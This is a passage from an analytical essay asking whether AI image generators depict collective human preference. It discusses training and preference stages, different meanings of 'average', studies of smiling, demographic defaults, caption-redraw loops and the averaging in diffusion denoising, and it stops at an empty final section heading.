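# Do image generators show the average of what people want? Training data, preference training and the meaning of collective preference

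## What could it mean for a picture to be the average of what people want?

An image generator is a trained model that produces pictures from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the generators inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A prompt leaves most of a picture open. For example, "a woman in a café" doesn't specify her expression, the light, or whether the result should look like a photograph or a painting, so the model has to fill these in. A model's default output is what it produces for the features a prompt leaves open.

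Different image generators produce similar pictures by default. Breunig, who writes about technology, describes shiny surfaces, bright light, waxy skin and too much bokeh (softly blurred background) in pictures from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. People call this the AI look. Krea (2026), a company that sells its own generator partly as a way to avoid this look, describes the usual result as "polished, safe, and nice".

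Some people think AI-generated pictures reflect human taste, looking as they do because people collectively like pictures of that kind.

### The claim and its rival

The strongest form of the claim is that a generator's pictures should come close to what people in general like, because it learns from a great many human choices at each of two stages. It first trains on an enormous collection of pictures that people chose to make and publish. According to this argument, one person's quirks count for little in a collection that large, and the generator learns what many people chose to depict, and how. Developers then ask people which of two generated pictures is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

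*Roadmap to Quantum Aesthetics*, a 2026 paper on art and computation, describes the output of generative AI as "the materialization of statistical regularities across massive digital collections of human expression". It also quotes the media theorist Lev Manovich, who warned in 2018 that systems built on aggregated behaviour might steer people towards whatever the majority prefers. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), of the annotation company Rapidata, gathered more than two million human judgments on 4,512 images to rank four finished generators, and report that their annotators' demographics reflect the world population. A developer could also train a generator on judgments collected this way.

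The newsletter writer Max Read holds a less flattering version of this view. He was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had asked his readers to tell AI pictures from human art and name a favourite. They got 60.6% right on average, and their most common favourite was an AI-generated café in an impressionist style. Read thinks the café belongs in a dentist's office, which is why he finds its popularity easy to believe. He says that generated images are "designed to please, not to provoke", and that people love kitsch. The poll supports this claim less than it seems to, because it surveyed only one blog's readers and they were mostly not judging default output. Alexander had left out pictures in the recognisable house style of DALL-E, then OpenAI's generator.

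Artists tried to paint what people want before image generators existed. In the 1990s, Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid set out to discover what a true people's art would look like, as Dia's *Komar + Melamid* (1995) explains. They had a polling firm ask 1,001 adults in the United States what they preferred in a painting, then painted *America's Most Wanted* from the results. They went on to more than a dozen other countries, and Dia's *Director's Introduction* reports that another 3,001 people filled in the questionnaire online. The respondents answered questions about paintings in general. None of them had seen or chosen the resulting painting, and the artists had to decide how to turn the survey results into a canvas.

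On the rival reading, generated pictures summarise a great deal of human activity, but not everyone's, and that activity doesn't amount to wanting. A generator shows what particular people photographed, posted, filtered and voted for. *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* (Goree, 2025) gives the example of Midjourney, which was asked for an armadillo and placed it in front of what look like the mesas of southern Utah, where no armadillos live. Goree argues that generators show the world "as we depict it", and that the depictions lean towards American visual culture. The model could therefore put an armadillo in Utah even if nobody wanted to see one there.

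Filtering training data introduces further preferences. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores images for beauty and that developers use to select training data. The audit found that the predictor favours images whose captions mention women and screens out images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Automated judges may also favour the tastes of one group of viewers. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared image ratings from 19 models with those of different groups of people. When scoring beauty, nearly all the models came closest to university-educated women aged 22 to 25. These models rate pictures rather than generate them, so the result is relevant to generators only where developers use such a model to guide training.

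Much of this dispute is about whether the people and pictures counted represent everyone. That is a question of fact, and if they don't, developers could in principle fix the problem by recruiting more widely. But even if every person on Earth had an equal say, the meaning of "the average of what people want" would still be unclear, because there are several ways to average and they can give different pictures. Seeing where each might come in takes some knowledge of how a generator is made.

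### How an image generator is made

*Beyond Pixels* (2025) lists the usual training stages, in order, as pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to match human preferences. Few developers publish the details, but *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes the training of Krea's own model at length. This makes it a useful case, although Krea is not a typical company because it is trying to escape the AI look.

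Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to imitate a collection of captioned images, and so learns which words go with which shapes, colours and styles. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then make a new picture from noise alone. Krea's pretraining collection contained billions of images, most of them with detailed captions written by another model.

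Developers filter the data before and during pretraining. Krea's team removed duplicates, AI-generated images and examples of over-represented concepts. They used beauty and quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, because they believed such scores carry hidden biases and penalize intentional blur. Thinning out over-represented concepts changes any average of the data, because what is most common online may no longer be most common in the training data.

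Fine-tuning continues the training on far fewer, more carefully chosen pictures. The Krea 2 team used a small, hand-curated set of "highly aesthetic images", which the public had not voted on, to push the model in directions the team found desirable.

Preference training then adjusts the generator so that people choose its pictures more often, or so that the pictures score higher on a preference model. A preference model, also called a reward model, takes a picture and its prompt and returns a number, which *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes as a prediction of how people would judge the picture's quality, its appeal and its fit to the prompt. Krea's team first trained on pairs of pictures that they produced and labelled automatically, then on human choices, all collected in house from people who knew the model's quirks. They used the preference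 data from this stage to build a preference model for general aesthetics, which they combined with three other scores, for following the prompt, for legible text and for the absence of faults such as extra fingers. So the human taste that shaped Krea 2 at this stage came from an in-house group. Other companies draw on wider pools, but the choices always come from some group of identifiable people.

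The last step, sampling, happens each time a user asks for a picture. The model starts from fresh noise and produces one of many possible pictures. A setting called guidance pushes the result towards features associated with the prompt, which usually reduces variety. Some systems also rewrite the prompt first. Krea's "prompt expander", a language model, turns a short request into a long caption, so part of what looks like the image model's default may come from the language model's prediction of what the user had in mind.

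### Mean, mode and distribution

For pictures, it matters whether "average" refers to a distribution, a mean or a mode. A distribution describes everything that occurs in a collection and how often. The mean is the sum of some quantity divided by the number of cases. The mode is the most frequent kind of case.

In a hypothetical set of 100 beach photographs, 55 show midday and have a brightness of 80 out of 100, and 45 show night and have a brightness of 10. The mean brightness is 48.5, roughly that of dusk, though none of the photographs shows dusk. The mode is midday. A model that had learned the distribution accurately would return midday beaches a little more than half the time and night beaches otherwise. A model that always returned midday would be mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on the most probable kind of picture and drops the rest. To show the mean, a model would have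 to return dusk every time.

Popular arguments often switch between the three. Huxiu's *AI，为什么总在画美女？* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title asks why AI is always drawing beautiful women, reports a psychological finding that composite faces look more attractive the closer they come to the average. It then reasons that because a generator samples from the distribution it learned from its training data, it will naturally produce near-average and therefore beautiful faces. The last step doesn't follow. Faithful samples from the distribution of human faces would include big noses and crooked teeth about as often as the training pictures do. If generators produce smoother faces than that, something has either skewed the training collection or narrowed the output. The feature itself suggests possible causes of both, including the number of sexualised photographs of women online and the rewards that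 platforms give for clicks.

Image generators do narrow the range of what people picture, at least in some cases. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, a study from November 2026, compared how people and models would picture various values. For the value "dare", people's answers included hiking, athletic training, travel and nightlife, while the models' pictures narrowed to hiking in the mountains. That looks much more like a mode than a mean, which would have to blend the different answers, such as hiking and nightlife.

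### Four things "average" can refer to

The most literal average is a blend of all the pictures. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton made composite portraits by projecting several faces onto one photographic plate. Schröter (2023), in *The AI Image, the Dream, and the Statistical Unconscious*, compares AI images with Freud's account of the method, in which shared features stand out and the rest cancel into a blur. The artist Hito Steyerl's term "mean images" expresses a similar idea, and Hartmann, whose project on facial beauty builds on it, describes an AI picture of a cat as an average of all the depictions of cats. Taken literally, this seems wrong about how the pictures look, since generated cats are sharp. Goree makes true blends by averaging many pictures pixel by pixel, and has to raise the contrast to stop them from all turning grey. These blends can still show how pictures tend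 to be composed. The one made from Midjourney's pictures has a blue band across the top third, a trace of the composition rules that photography teachers give to beginners.

"Average" can also mean the most common picture in a collection, its mode. The entrepreneur Philip Rosedale has this sense in mind in *Avoiding Homogenization with AI* when he predicts that AI action films will feature the F-14 Tomcat, a fighter jet familiar from films, rather than less photographed aircraft. Like the blend, the most common picture reflects preferences only indirectly. People photograph what they like, but also what is nearby, what their employer pays for and what other people have already photographed.

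Ratings measure people's tastes directly. If everyone scores every picture, the average taste could be the picture with the highest mean rating. If people instead vote between pictures two at a time, it could be the picture that wins a majority against each of the others, though with three or more pictures there may be no such winner. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticize training on general taste in *Position*. They accept that "a mean or mode" of human preference exists, "merely in a statistical sense", but object that a model aligned to it serves an imaginary person and not the actual user. This groups the mean with the mode, although the two can differ.

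A small example shows how much the meanings of "average" can differ. Ten people rate three pictures from 0 to 10, and a training collection contains some of the pictures more often than others.

| Picture | Share of the collection | Rating from four people | Rating from the other six | Mean rating | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | beats B 6–4, loses to C 4–6 |
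| B | 60% | 10 | 3 | 5.8 | loses to A and to C, 4–6 each |
| C | 10% | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | beats A and B, 6–4 each |

B is by far the most common picture, but it loses both of its votes. It may be common because the four people who love it post a lot or because it is easy to take, and we can't tell which from the 60% alone. A has the highest mean rating, though it is nobody's favourite. C wins every vote but has the lowest mean rating of the three. The blend, six parts B to three parts A and one part C, is a murky overlay that no one has rated.

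None of these answers is a mistake. A seems the sensible choice for a waiting room that all ten people must share, since no one there would mind it much. But if one of the six had given B a 6 instead of a 3, B would have come out ahead with an average of 6.1. C would still have won its votes, because a vote records only which picture a person ranks higher. Votes therefore don't measure how strongly people feel. When C defeats B, six people gain four points each and four people lose eight each, so the group is less satisfied in total, assuming different people's ratings can be added together.

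Unlike the waiting room, a generator could show B to the four and C to the six, for a mean rating of 8.2, well above that of any single picture. Krea's engineers, whom Breunig quotes, made a similar point about merging the tastes of a fan of high fashion photography with those of a fan of minimalist drawing. They wrote that the combined preference is "not biased enough to make either party happy".

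In real systems, pretraining probably doesn't simply yield average B, scores average A and pairwise choices average C, because so much filtering, curation and guidance comes in between. That leaves open which of these averages, if any, a trained generator reproduces, and whether any of them should be called "collective preference".

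## Are generated pictures really more uniform and more cheerful?

Explanations of the AI look tend to assume that generated pictures are more alike and more cheerful than other pictures. The claim that they are more alike is fairly well supported, at least for pictures from any one model. Whether they are more cheerful depends heavily on the generator and the prompt, and the example that made this claim famous is a poor test of it.

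### The smiling warriors

In March 2023 an anonymous Reddit user posted 18 Midjourney pictures of soldiers and warriors of the past taking selfies. The groups included samurai, Aztec warriors, Spanish conquistadors and French soldiers of the First World War, and all of them grinned at the camera. Many Reddit users found this touching, but KMWorld's *When AI's eyes are smiling* quotes one who disagreed: "It doesn't 'humanize' them. It Americanizes them."

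A week after the post, the essayist Jenka Gurfinkel (2023) developed that complaint into an argument in *AI and the American Smile*. Gurfinkel, who emigrated to the United States from the former Soviet Union, starts with evidence that smiling customs differ. In 2006 the linguist Maria Arapova asked 130 students what they would do after catching a stranger's eye in public. Ninety per cent of the Americans and Europeans chose the answer that included a smile, compared with 15% of the Russians. A later study of more than 5,000 people in 44 cultures, by the psychologist Kuba Krys, found that people from countries with more corrupt governments were more likely to rate a smiling face as dishonest.

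Gurfinkel then compares the generated warriors with real photographs. The Native American chiefs in a picture from 1865 look stern, and so do Eastern European soldiers in a selfie from 2023. She concludes that models trained mostly on American-influenced pictures are producing "a new visual monoculture of facial expressions". She admits that outsiders took many of the old photographs and brought their own ideas of how Native people should look, which weakens her comparison.

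The Canadian writer Stephen Downes raised a more basic problem, that the prompt contained the words "Everyone smiling directly at the camera." If so, the warriors smiled because the user had asked for smiles. The wording is hard to confirm, since neither Gurfinkel's essay nor the press coverage includes the prompt. But it fits the poster's comment to Newsweek that pictures of smiling people are "contagious" and help viewers feel close to the past. Oliver Bendel's follow-up project, described in Robophilosophy's *American Smile*, has the same flaw, since he looked for the American smile in DALL·E 3 by requesting smiling people from different eras and cultures.

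Downes also questions what a correct picture would have looked like. No Aztec warrior ever took a selfie, so there is no fact to check the picture against, and the great majority of selfies show people smiling broadly. The disagreement is partly about which existing images the picture should resemble. A broad grin is typical of selfies but not of nineteenth-century portraits of Native Americans, and a request for a selfie of Native American warriors draws on both.

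The case still shows a default in the kind of smile, though a much smaller one than Gurfinkel describes. A request for smiling people doesn't say how wide the smiles should be or whether teeth should show, and Midjourney produced much the same smile for every culture. A test of her larger claim would have to run the 18 requests with and without the sentence about smiling, and count the smiles.

KMWorld's writer came a little closer to such a test with Google's Gemini. Gemini declined to make an anachronistic selfie of Native American warriors from the mid-1800s, but offered a version with a mirror in place of the phone and described a group that "smiles and laughs together". The request hadn't mentioned smiling, but the writer had also asked Gemini how smiling varies across cultures, possibly in the same conversation. Gemini also gave only one written description and no picture. At most,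 this suggests that a smile can come from the language model that rewrites the prompt.

### Smiles nobody asked for

Better evidence comes from prompts that leave the expression open. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1, in two batches about four weeks apart in March and April 2025. Every prompt asked for a colour portrait photograph. For 768 of the pictures, the only other detail in the prompt was whether to show a man or a woman.

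All 258 DALL·E faces in that group smiled, and so did 249 of the 256 Stable Diffusion faces, but only two of Midjourney's 256 faces did.

A later version of Midjourney, which made the grinning warriors, hardly ever produced a smile when the prompt didn't ask for one. The comparison is imperfect, because a single portrait is not a group selfie and Midjourney had changed a good deal in two years. But the result makes Downes's explanation of the warriors more plausible.

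About 66% of all the faces smiled, but none of the three generators had a rate close to that average. An overall smile rate for AI would depend mostly on which generators a researcher included.

Whether generated portraits are *more* cheerful than photographs also depends on how often people smile in comparable photographs. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured unprompted expressions against such a base rate, and Weinmann and colleagues didn't collect one. Still, their numbers show that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney can't both match the share of smiles in real portraits, whatever it is. If that share is between, say, 10% and 90%, all three generators have reduced a mix of expressions to a single one. The most common expression in photographs can't be both a smile and a straight face, so the general habits of photographers are unlikely to explain all three results, unless the companies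 trained on very different collections.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined 602 workplace images from the image generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram and found many more straight faces.

| Study | Generator | Kind of picture | Women smiling | Men smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinmann and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Portrait | 100% | 100% |
| *The Digital Mirror* | DALL·E 3 | Workplace | 66.7% | 27.6% |
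| *The Digital Mirror* | Ideogram | Workplace | 74.5% | 33.3% |

In one study, every man in DALL·E 3's portraits smiled, while in another, almost three quarters of the men in its workplace pictures did not. Differences in the prompts and in how the studies coded a smile could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even a single generator seems to have no fixed level of cheerfulness. How often people smile depends on the kind of picture the prompt suggests, and the word "portrait" may make smiles more likely.

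A difference between women and men recurs across the studies. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reported that in images from three older generators, women looked happier and men more often looked neutral or angry. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count smiling and unsmiling faces, but nearly everyone or nearly no one smiled, so the count was useless for comparing men with women. Instead, they measured how strongly the lips curved. They drew a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaged the two angles at the corners, so that a wider smile gives a larger number. Among the smiling faces from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, women averaged 16.6 degrees and men 14.0. Gender accounted for about 18% of the variation in these angles, and the choice of generator for about 24%.

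Women's heads also tilted further to the side, by 7.7 degrees on average against 5.6 for men, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation (the usual spread among the pictures). Most of it came from DALL·E 3, and Midjourney showed no reliable difference. Men's faces filled more of the frame, 13% against 10%, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, although Stable Diffusion showed no gap. Psychologists have linked smiling and head tilts to lower perceived dominance, so Weinmann and colleagues treat them as signs of stereotyping. Smiles, then, aren't spread evenly across the people a generator depicts. Real photographs have a similar skew, including a century of American school yearbooks that the researchers cite, so the generators may have picked it up from them.

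The same experiment also found an especially stark case of uniformity. The remaining 576 prompts asked for a "person", a "warm person" or a "competent person". Across the three generators, 73% of the people shown for "person" were women, compared with 23% for "competent person". In Stable Diffusion's pictures, 56 of the 64 people were women for "person" and all 64 were men for "competent person", so adding one adjective reversed a nearly uniform result.

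### Who appears by default

A short prompt leaves open not only a person's expression but also who that person is. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied which people appear. They generated 1,000 photorealistic portraits of "a person" with each of eight publicly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They then repeated this with the person described as happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful, for a total of 56,000 faces. They used other models to estimate each face's age, gender, race and attractiveness.

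The most consistent result was that the models overrepresented young adults. When the prompt had no emotion word, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces from six of the eight models. This was still true when Wei and colleagues compared the Western models with American and European populations, and the Chinese models with China's. Most models also produced far too many White faces relative to the world population. In three of them the share was above 80%, while the researchers' estimate for the global population is about 11%. Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, was an exception, with roughly 90% Asian faces.

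Wei and colleagues also looked at the 24 possible combinations of two genders, four racial groups and three age bands. In a typical model, 16 or 17 of these combinations each accounted for less than 1% of faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with about 5.3% in an estimate from world population figures, and four of the models produced none in 1,000 attempts.

Each model is narrow, but not all in the same way. Women made up 95% of the faces from one Western model, SANA, and 3% of the faces from another, Proteus. Wei and colleagues write that Western and Chinese models converge on similar biases. This is true of the group averages, with about 38% women from the four Western models and about 47% from the four Chinese models, but individual models ranged from 3% to 95%. The data show that a model's country of origin predicts little about its default person, but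 not that all eight models share the same default.

The idea that generators reveal a collective ideal would be more plausible if all eight models had settled on the same person, because human taste or human photography could then be a common cause. Such a cause could still explain why all eight lean towards young people, but it can't explain gender, on which the models disagree strongly.

The attractiveness classifier, which was trained on human ratings, sorted about four fifths of the faces generated under the neutral prompt into the medium category, 16% into high and 3.4% into low. Unattractive faces were rare, but these results don't support the complaint that AI always draws beautiful people. It is hard to say how flattering the pictures are without the same figures for a representative sample of real people. The classifier was also less reliable for women, with an error rate of 22.7%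 against 9.3% for men.

Adding a negative emotion changed the faces' age, race, attractiveness and gender as well as their expression. Under "angry", the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40%, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 54%. Under "disgusted", the share of White faces rose from 49% to 81%, the share of Asian faces fell from 26% to 2%, and the share with low attractiveness rose from 3.4% to 46%. All four negative emotions raised the proportion of men. This only partly matches human stereotypes, which tie anger and disgust to men but sadness and fear to women.

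Asking for "happy" faces changed the mix of people least. The researchers measured each shift by total variation distance, the share of faces that would have to move to another category to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over gender, race and age, it was 0.17 for happiness and 0.48 for anger. These results support the claim that the people who appear as "happy" resemble the people who appear by default, but they don't show that the default person already looks happy, because the measure ignores expression. Wei and colleagues state that they measured which groups appear, not whether viewers would see the requested emotion in the faces. The happy faces weren't rated as more attractive, and the share in the high attractiveness category fell slightly, from 16% to 12%.

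### A hundred rounds of describing and redrawing

People who complain of sameness usually mean that scenes, lighting and composition, as well as faces, look alike whatever the user typed. A slight tendency toward sameness would be hard to see in any one picture, but repetition can magnify it.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau built a loop from two models in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025). Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt. LLaVA, a model that describes images, then described the picture in up to 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers chose 100 dissimilar starting prompts and ran each at seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's wording, which gave 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

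One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while the outcome of a fragile peace deal was uncertain. Within a few rounds, the picture showed people reading in a library. The library then became grander, and the run ended with a luxurious red room.

To measure the drift, the researchers turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. By the end of a run, descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting points, so very little of the original meaning was left. Most of the movement came early, and after about 20 rounds the change from one round to the next had settled between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the randomness setting.

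The researchers then sorted the 700 final descriptions with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to the centre of its cluster. They chose 12 clusters because adding more did little to improve the fit. The clusters include stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms, city streets at night, pastoral villages, food and domestic scenes, and sport. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music".

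The convergence looks real, but the count of 12 clusters deserves less weight than it has received. K-means will divide any set of texts into clusters, even if they form no natural groups. When the researchers analysed each randomness setting separately, they got between 14 and 20 clusters, more than in the pooled data. They take this to mean that the settings lead to overlapping destinations, which may be right, but it also shows how much the count depends on the procedure. A cluster count for the 100 starting prompts would make the figure of 12 easier to interpret.

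It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from the image generator. The researchers told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which seems likely to push a plain office towards a cathedral over 100 rounds. When they tried four image generators with four describing models, at 40 runs per combination, clusters of similar pictures appeared again. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved between rounds, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. These figures measure only differences between models, so all four image generators could still share the same tendency. But they make the experiment weaker evidence about image generators than its headline result suggests.

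The loop is better evidence of the direction in which these systems lean than of how far an ordinary picture leans, because repetition can turn a slight lean into a near certainty. In an invented example, each round has a 3% chance of turning a scene into one of the stock motifs, and scenes never turn back. After 100 rounds, about 95% of runs would have ended in a stock motif, although someone who asked for a single picture would get one only 3% of the time. Experiments in which people pass stories or drawings along a chain from memory work in a similar way, and drift towards whatever the participants find easiest to remember or most natural.

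That direction is towards conventional and dramatic pictures, and only sometimes towards cheerful ones. The list includes village scenes and home cooking, but also storms and dark churches.

### Fear ahead of joy

*Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) finds that the dominant mood of generated pictures is not cheerful. Mehta and Buntain took 10,000 prompts that users had given to Stable Diffusion and compared the emotion in each prompt with the emotion that the resulting picture evokes. They used one classifier to label the prompts and another to label the pictures, then mapped both sets of labels onto anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

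Pictures conveyed fear about 60% of the time when the prompt did, and nearly 40% of the time when it did not. Both rates were the highest of the six emotions. In a later version of the paper, Mehta and Buntain gave a sample of the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which returned 1,642 pictures, and to Stable Diffusion XL. Fear again ranked first on both measures. Joy ranked second each time, so by the same standard these generators also add joy more readily than anger, disgust or sadness.

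Mehta and Buntain suspect that frightening pictures are over-represented in the training data because such content attracts attention online. They also checked whether their picture classifier overestimated fear. It performed reasonably on photographs that people had labelled by hand, and its results leaned towards joy when they gave it random visual noise.

The picture classifier also has no neutral category, so it must assign some emotion even to a plain street or a chair. A more serious problem is that words and pictures convey emotion differently. The prompt "an ancient dragon above a ruined castle" contains no word for fear, and a text classifier might label it as curiosity or admiration. If the generator returns a menacing dragon, the comparison attributes the fear to the generator, although the user probably wanted it. The two sets of labels were only very weakly correlated, and the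 highest correlation, for fear, was just 0.06. Running captioned illustrations by human artists through the same two classifiers would show how much of the apparent bias comes from the method.

Even if we accept the result, it doesn't contradict the smiling portraits. Mehta and Buntain classified whole pictures, most of which came from prompts that asked for something more elaborate than a portrait, while Weinmann and colleagues looked only at faces. Both studies tested Stable Diffusion XL, which gave nearly every man and woman a smile when the prompt asked for a portrait, but whose pictures leaned towards fear when the prompts came from the public.

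## Does learning from a large image collection produce the average picture?

When Weinmann and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for portraits, nearly all the faces smiled. Either nearly all the faces in the training portraits smile, or something later in the process removed the unsmiling ones. Learning from the collection shouldn't remove them, because a model that has learned well produces smiling and unsmiling portraits in roughly the proportions of its training data. A diffusion model computes averages as it works, but its finished pictures aren't averages. Much of the loss of variety comes later, from guidance, methods that make generators faster, and preference training.

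### Learning to remove noise

In pretraining, the developer's software takes a picture from the collection, adds random noise to it, and has the model predict the original from the noisy version and the caption. The noise ranges from barely visible to so strong that almost nothing of the picture is left. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = E ‖ D(x₀ + σε, σ, c) − x₀ ‖²

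Here x₀ is the original picture, c is its caption, ε is random noise and σ is the strength of the noise. D is the model's prediction, and E is the average over all pictures, noises and strengths. Training therefore penalizes the squared distance between the prediction and the original. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another common form, in which the model predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. A subtraction then gives the predicted picture.

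Many different originals could have produced the same noisy picture. With a squared penalty, the best prediction is the average of those originals, weighted by their probability. Suppose that 70% of the portraits with a certain caption show a smile (+1) and 30% don't (−1). If the noise hides the face completely, a guess of +1 is right 70% of the time but has a penalty of 4 (the square of 2) the rest of the time, or 1.2 on average. A guess of 0.4 is never right, but its average penalty is 0.84, the lowest possible. As a picture, 0.4 would be a blurred face with a faint smile, much like one of Galton's composites.

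When some of the face shows through the noise, the best guess depends on the noisy value x:

best guess = tanh(x/σ² + ½ ln(7/3))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The first term inside it is the evidence from the noisy portrait, which counts for more as the noise gets weaker. The second term comes from the 70/30 split in the collection. At very high noise the first term is close to zero, so the guess is close to 0.4, the mean of the collection. At low noise the first term is nearly always far from zero, so the guess is close to +1 or −1.

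### From averages to finished pictures

The sampler makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and lowering the noise level in steps. Each step moves the picture part of the way towards the model's current best guess, and the model then makes a new guess at the lower noise level. For example, a step that halves the noise moves the picture halfway to the guess.

The table shows two runs of this process in the smile example that differ only in their starting noise. The steps are so small that rounding doesn't matter.

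| Noise strength σ | Run A: value | Run A: best guess | Run B: value | Run B: best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.00 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −2.22 | 0.17 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 1 | −0.79 | −0.35 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | −0.87 | −1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0 | −1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |

Both runs begin with nearly the same guess, close to the mean of 0.4, but run A ends with a straight face and run B with a smile. Because the picture here is a single number, two runs can never cross, so the lowest 30% of starting values end at −1 (a straight face) and the other 70% end at +1 (a smile). No finished sample is 0.4. A sampler that returned its first guess from pure noise would produce the blurred average every time.

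The result also holds for real pictures, which consist of a great many numbers. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version, in which following the conditional average through all the noise levels turns random noise into new samples from the data distribution. This assumes that the model has learned the right average at every level, which no real model has done perfectly.

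Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, compared how often attributes appear in generated and real images. They trained diffusion models, without captions or guidance, on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated faces and a set of real ones. The smallest average difference in the share of faces with an attribute was 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes and 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees. The classifier may account for part of the larger difference, because many faces lie near its cut-off for these attributes, so a slight change in the faces moves many of them across it. For photographs of clothes, the two figures were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

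These are small errors compared with a jump from, say, 70% smiles to 97%. But the averages leave out the direction of each error, so they don't show whether common attributes gained at the expense of rare ones. The models also learned from narrow collections, and a general image generator has a harder task. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) found that a model without class labels got the proportions of different classes partly wrong. When the researchers used a version that takes a class label and requested equal numbers of each class, the proportions were right to within sampling error.

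### Steyerl's "mean images"

In *Mean Images*, the 2023 essay the term comes from, Steyerl likens generated pictures to Galton's composites and writes that they "converge around the average, the median". She had found photographs of herself in LAION-5B, the collection of 5.8 billion captioned images that Stable Diffusion drew its training images from. She asked the model for "an image of hito steyerl" and got an unflattering portrait, which she calls an approximation of how society sees her.

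This is wrong as an account of the mechanism. The composite exists only as an early estimate inside the sampler, and different starting noise would have produced a different portrait of Steyerl. The average and the median also differ. In the smile example, the mean is 0.4 and the median is +1.

Steyerl calls it a paradox that the pictures are based on means and yet converge towards "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic bodies. Averaging can't explain this, because the average of many body shapes would be an ordinary body shape. If generated bodies are thinner than almost any in the photographs, some other process has made them that thin.

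Steyerl's argument about social norms doesn't depend on averaging. A model that reproduces its image collection faithfully also reproduces the collection's patterns, including which faces go with which words. In *An Incredibly Average Face*, Hartmann generated 31,200 portraits by pairing 40 starting noises with every combination of several words for beauty, subject and style. In the collages she made from some of them, "beautiful" and "ugly" faces seemed to differ largely in how young the skin looked. In the style of professional photography, the "beautiful" portraits were also softer and blurrier, and the "ugly" ones had more contrast. This is her impression of a sample, not a count, but it illustrates the kind of norm Steyerl has in mind, in which a word of praise is linked to a certain look. A model can pick up that link without averaging any faces.

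Steyerl also asks whose mean the pictures show, and the question applies equally to a distribution. She stresses that the people who uploaded the pictures in LAION-5B were not paid and have no stake in the models. This matters for collective preference as well as for fairness. Someone who posts a wedding photograph wants their friends to see it and isn't expressing a preference about what an image generator should produce when a stranger asks for "a bride".

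### What a collection of pictures records

A photograph usually gets into such a collection because someone took it, kept it and posted it with some text nearby. Each step leaves some pictures out. Imagine 200 portraits, of which 100 show people smiling. People keep 70 of the smiling portraits and 50 of the others, then post 35 and 15 of those. Smiles now appear in 70% of the posted portraits, compared with half of the original 200. A model that reproduced the collection faithfully would also show smiles in 70% of its portraits. That figure reflects the preferences of the people who took and posted the pictures about how they appear to others.

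Some of those people were selling things. The Baffler (2025) reports that LAION-5B drew over 155 million images from Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify, a platform for online shops. A merchant who photographs a mug in soft morning light shows what they expect customers to buy. But the two sites supplied only about 5% of the collection, so they can't explain much about it alone.

Captions matter too, because the model learns which pictures go with which words, and people often leave out what they take for granted. Suppose again that 70% of portraits show a smile, and that captions mention the smile in half of those cases. Among the portraits whose captions don't mention a smile, 35 out of 65 show one, or about 54%. A prompt that doesn't mention expression resembles these captions, so the model's default output would be closer to an even split between smiling and unsmiling portraits than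 the collection as a whole.

When software writes the captions, as it did for Krea 2, the way it describes pictures also affects what the image model learns. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite the long captions in shorter forms, so that the image model would also learn from brief ones. The image model's output for "a portrait" then depends partly on which details the language model dropped. The Krea team also thinned out over-represented concepts. They searched the captions for about five million concepts from Wikipedia and favoured pictures of rare ones when choosing data for a later training stage.

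### A century of smiling for the camera

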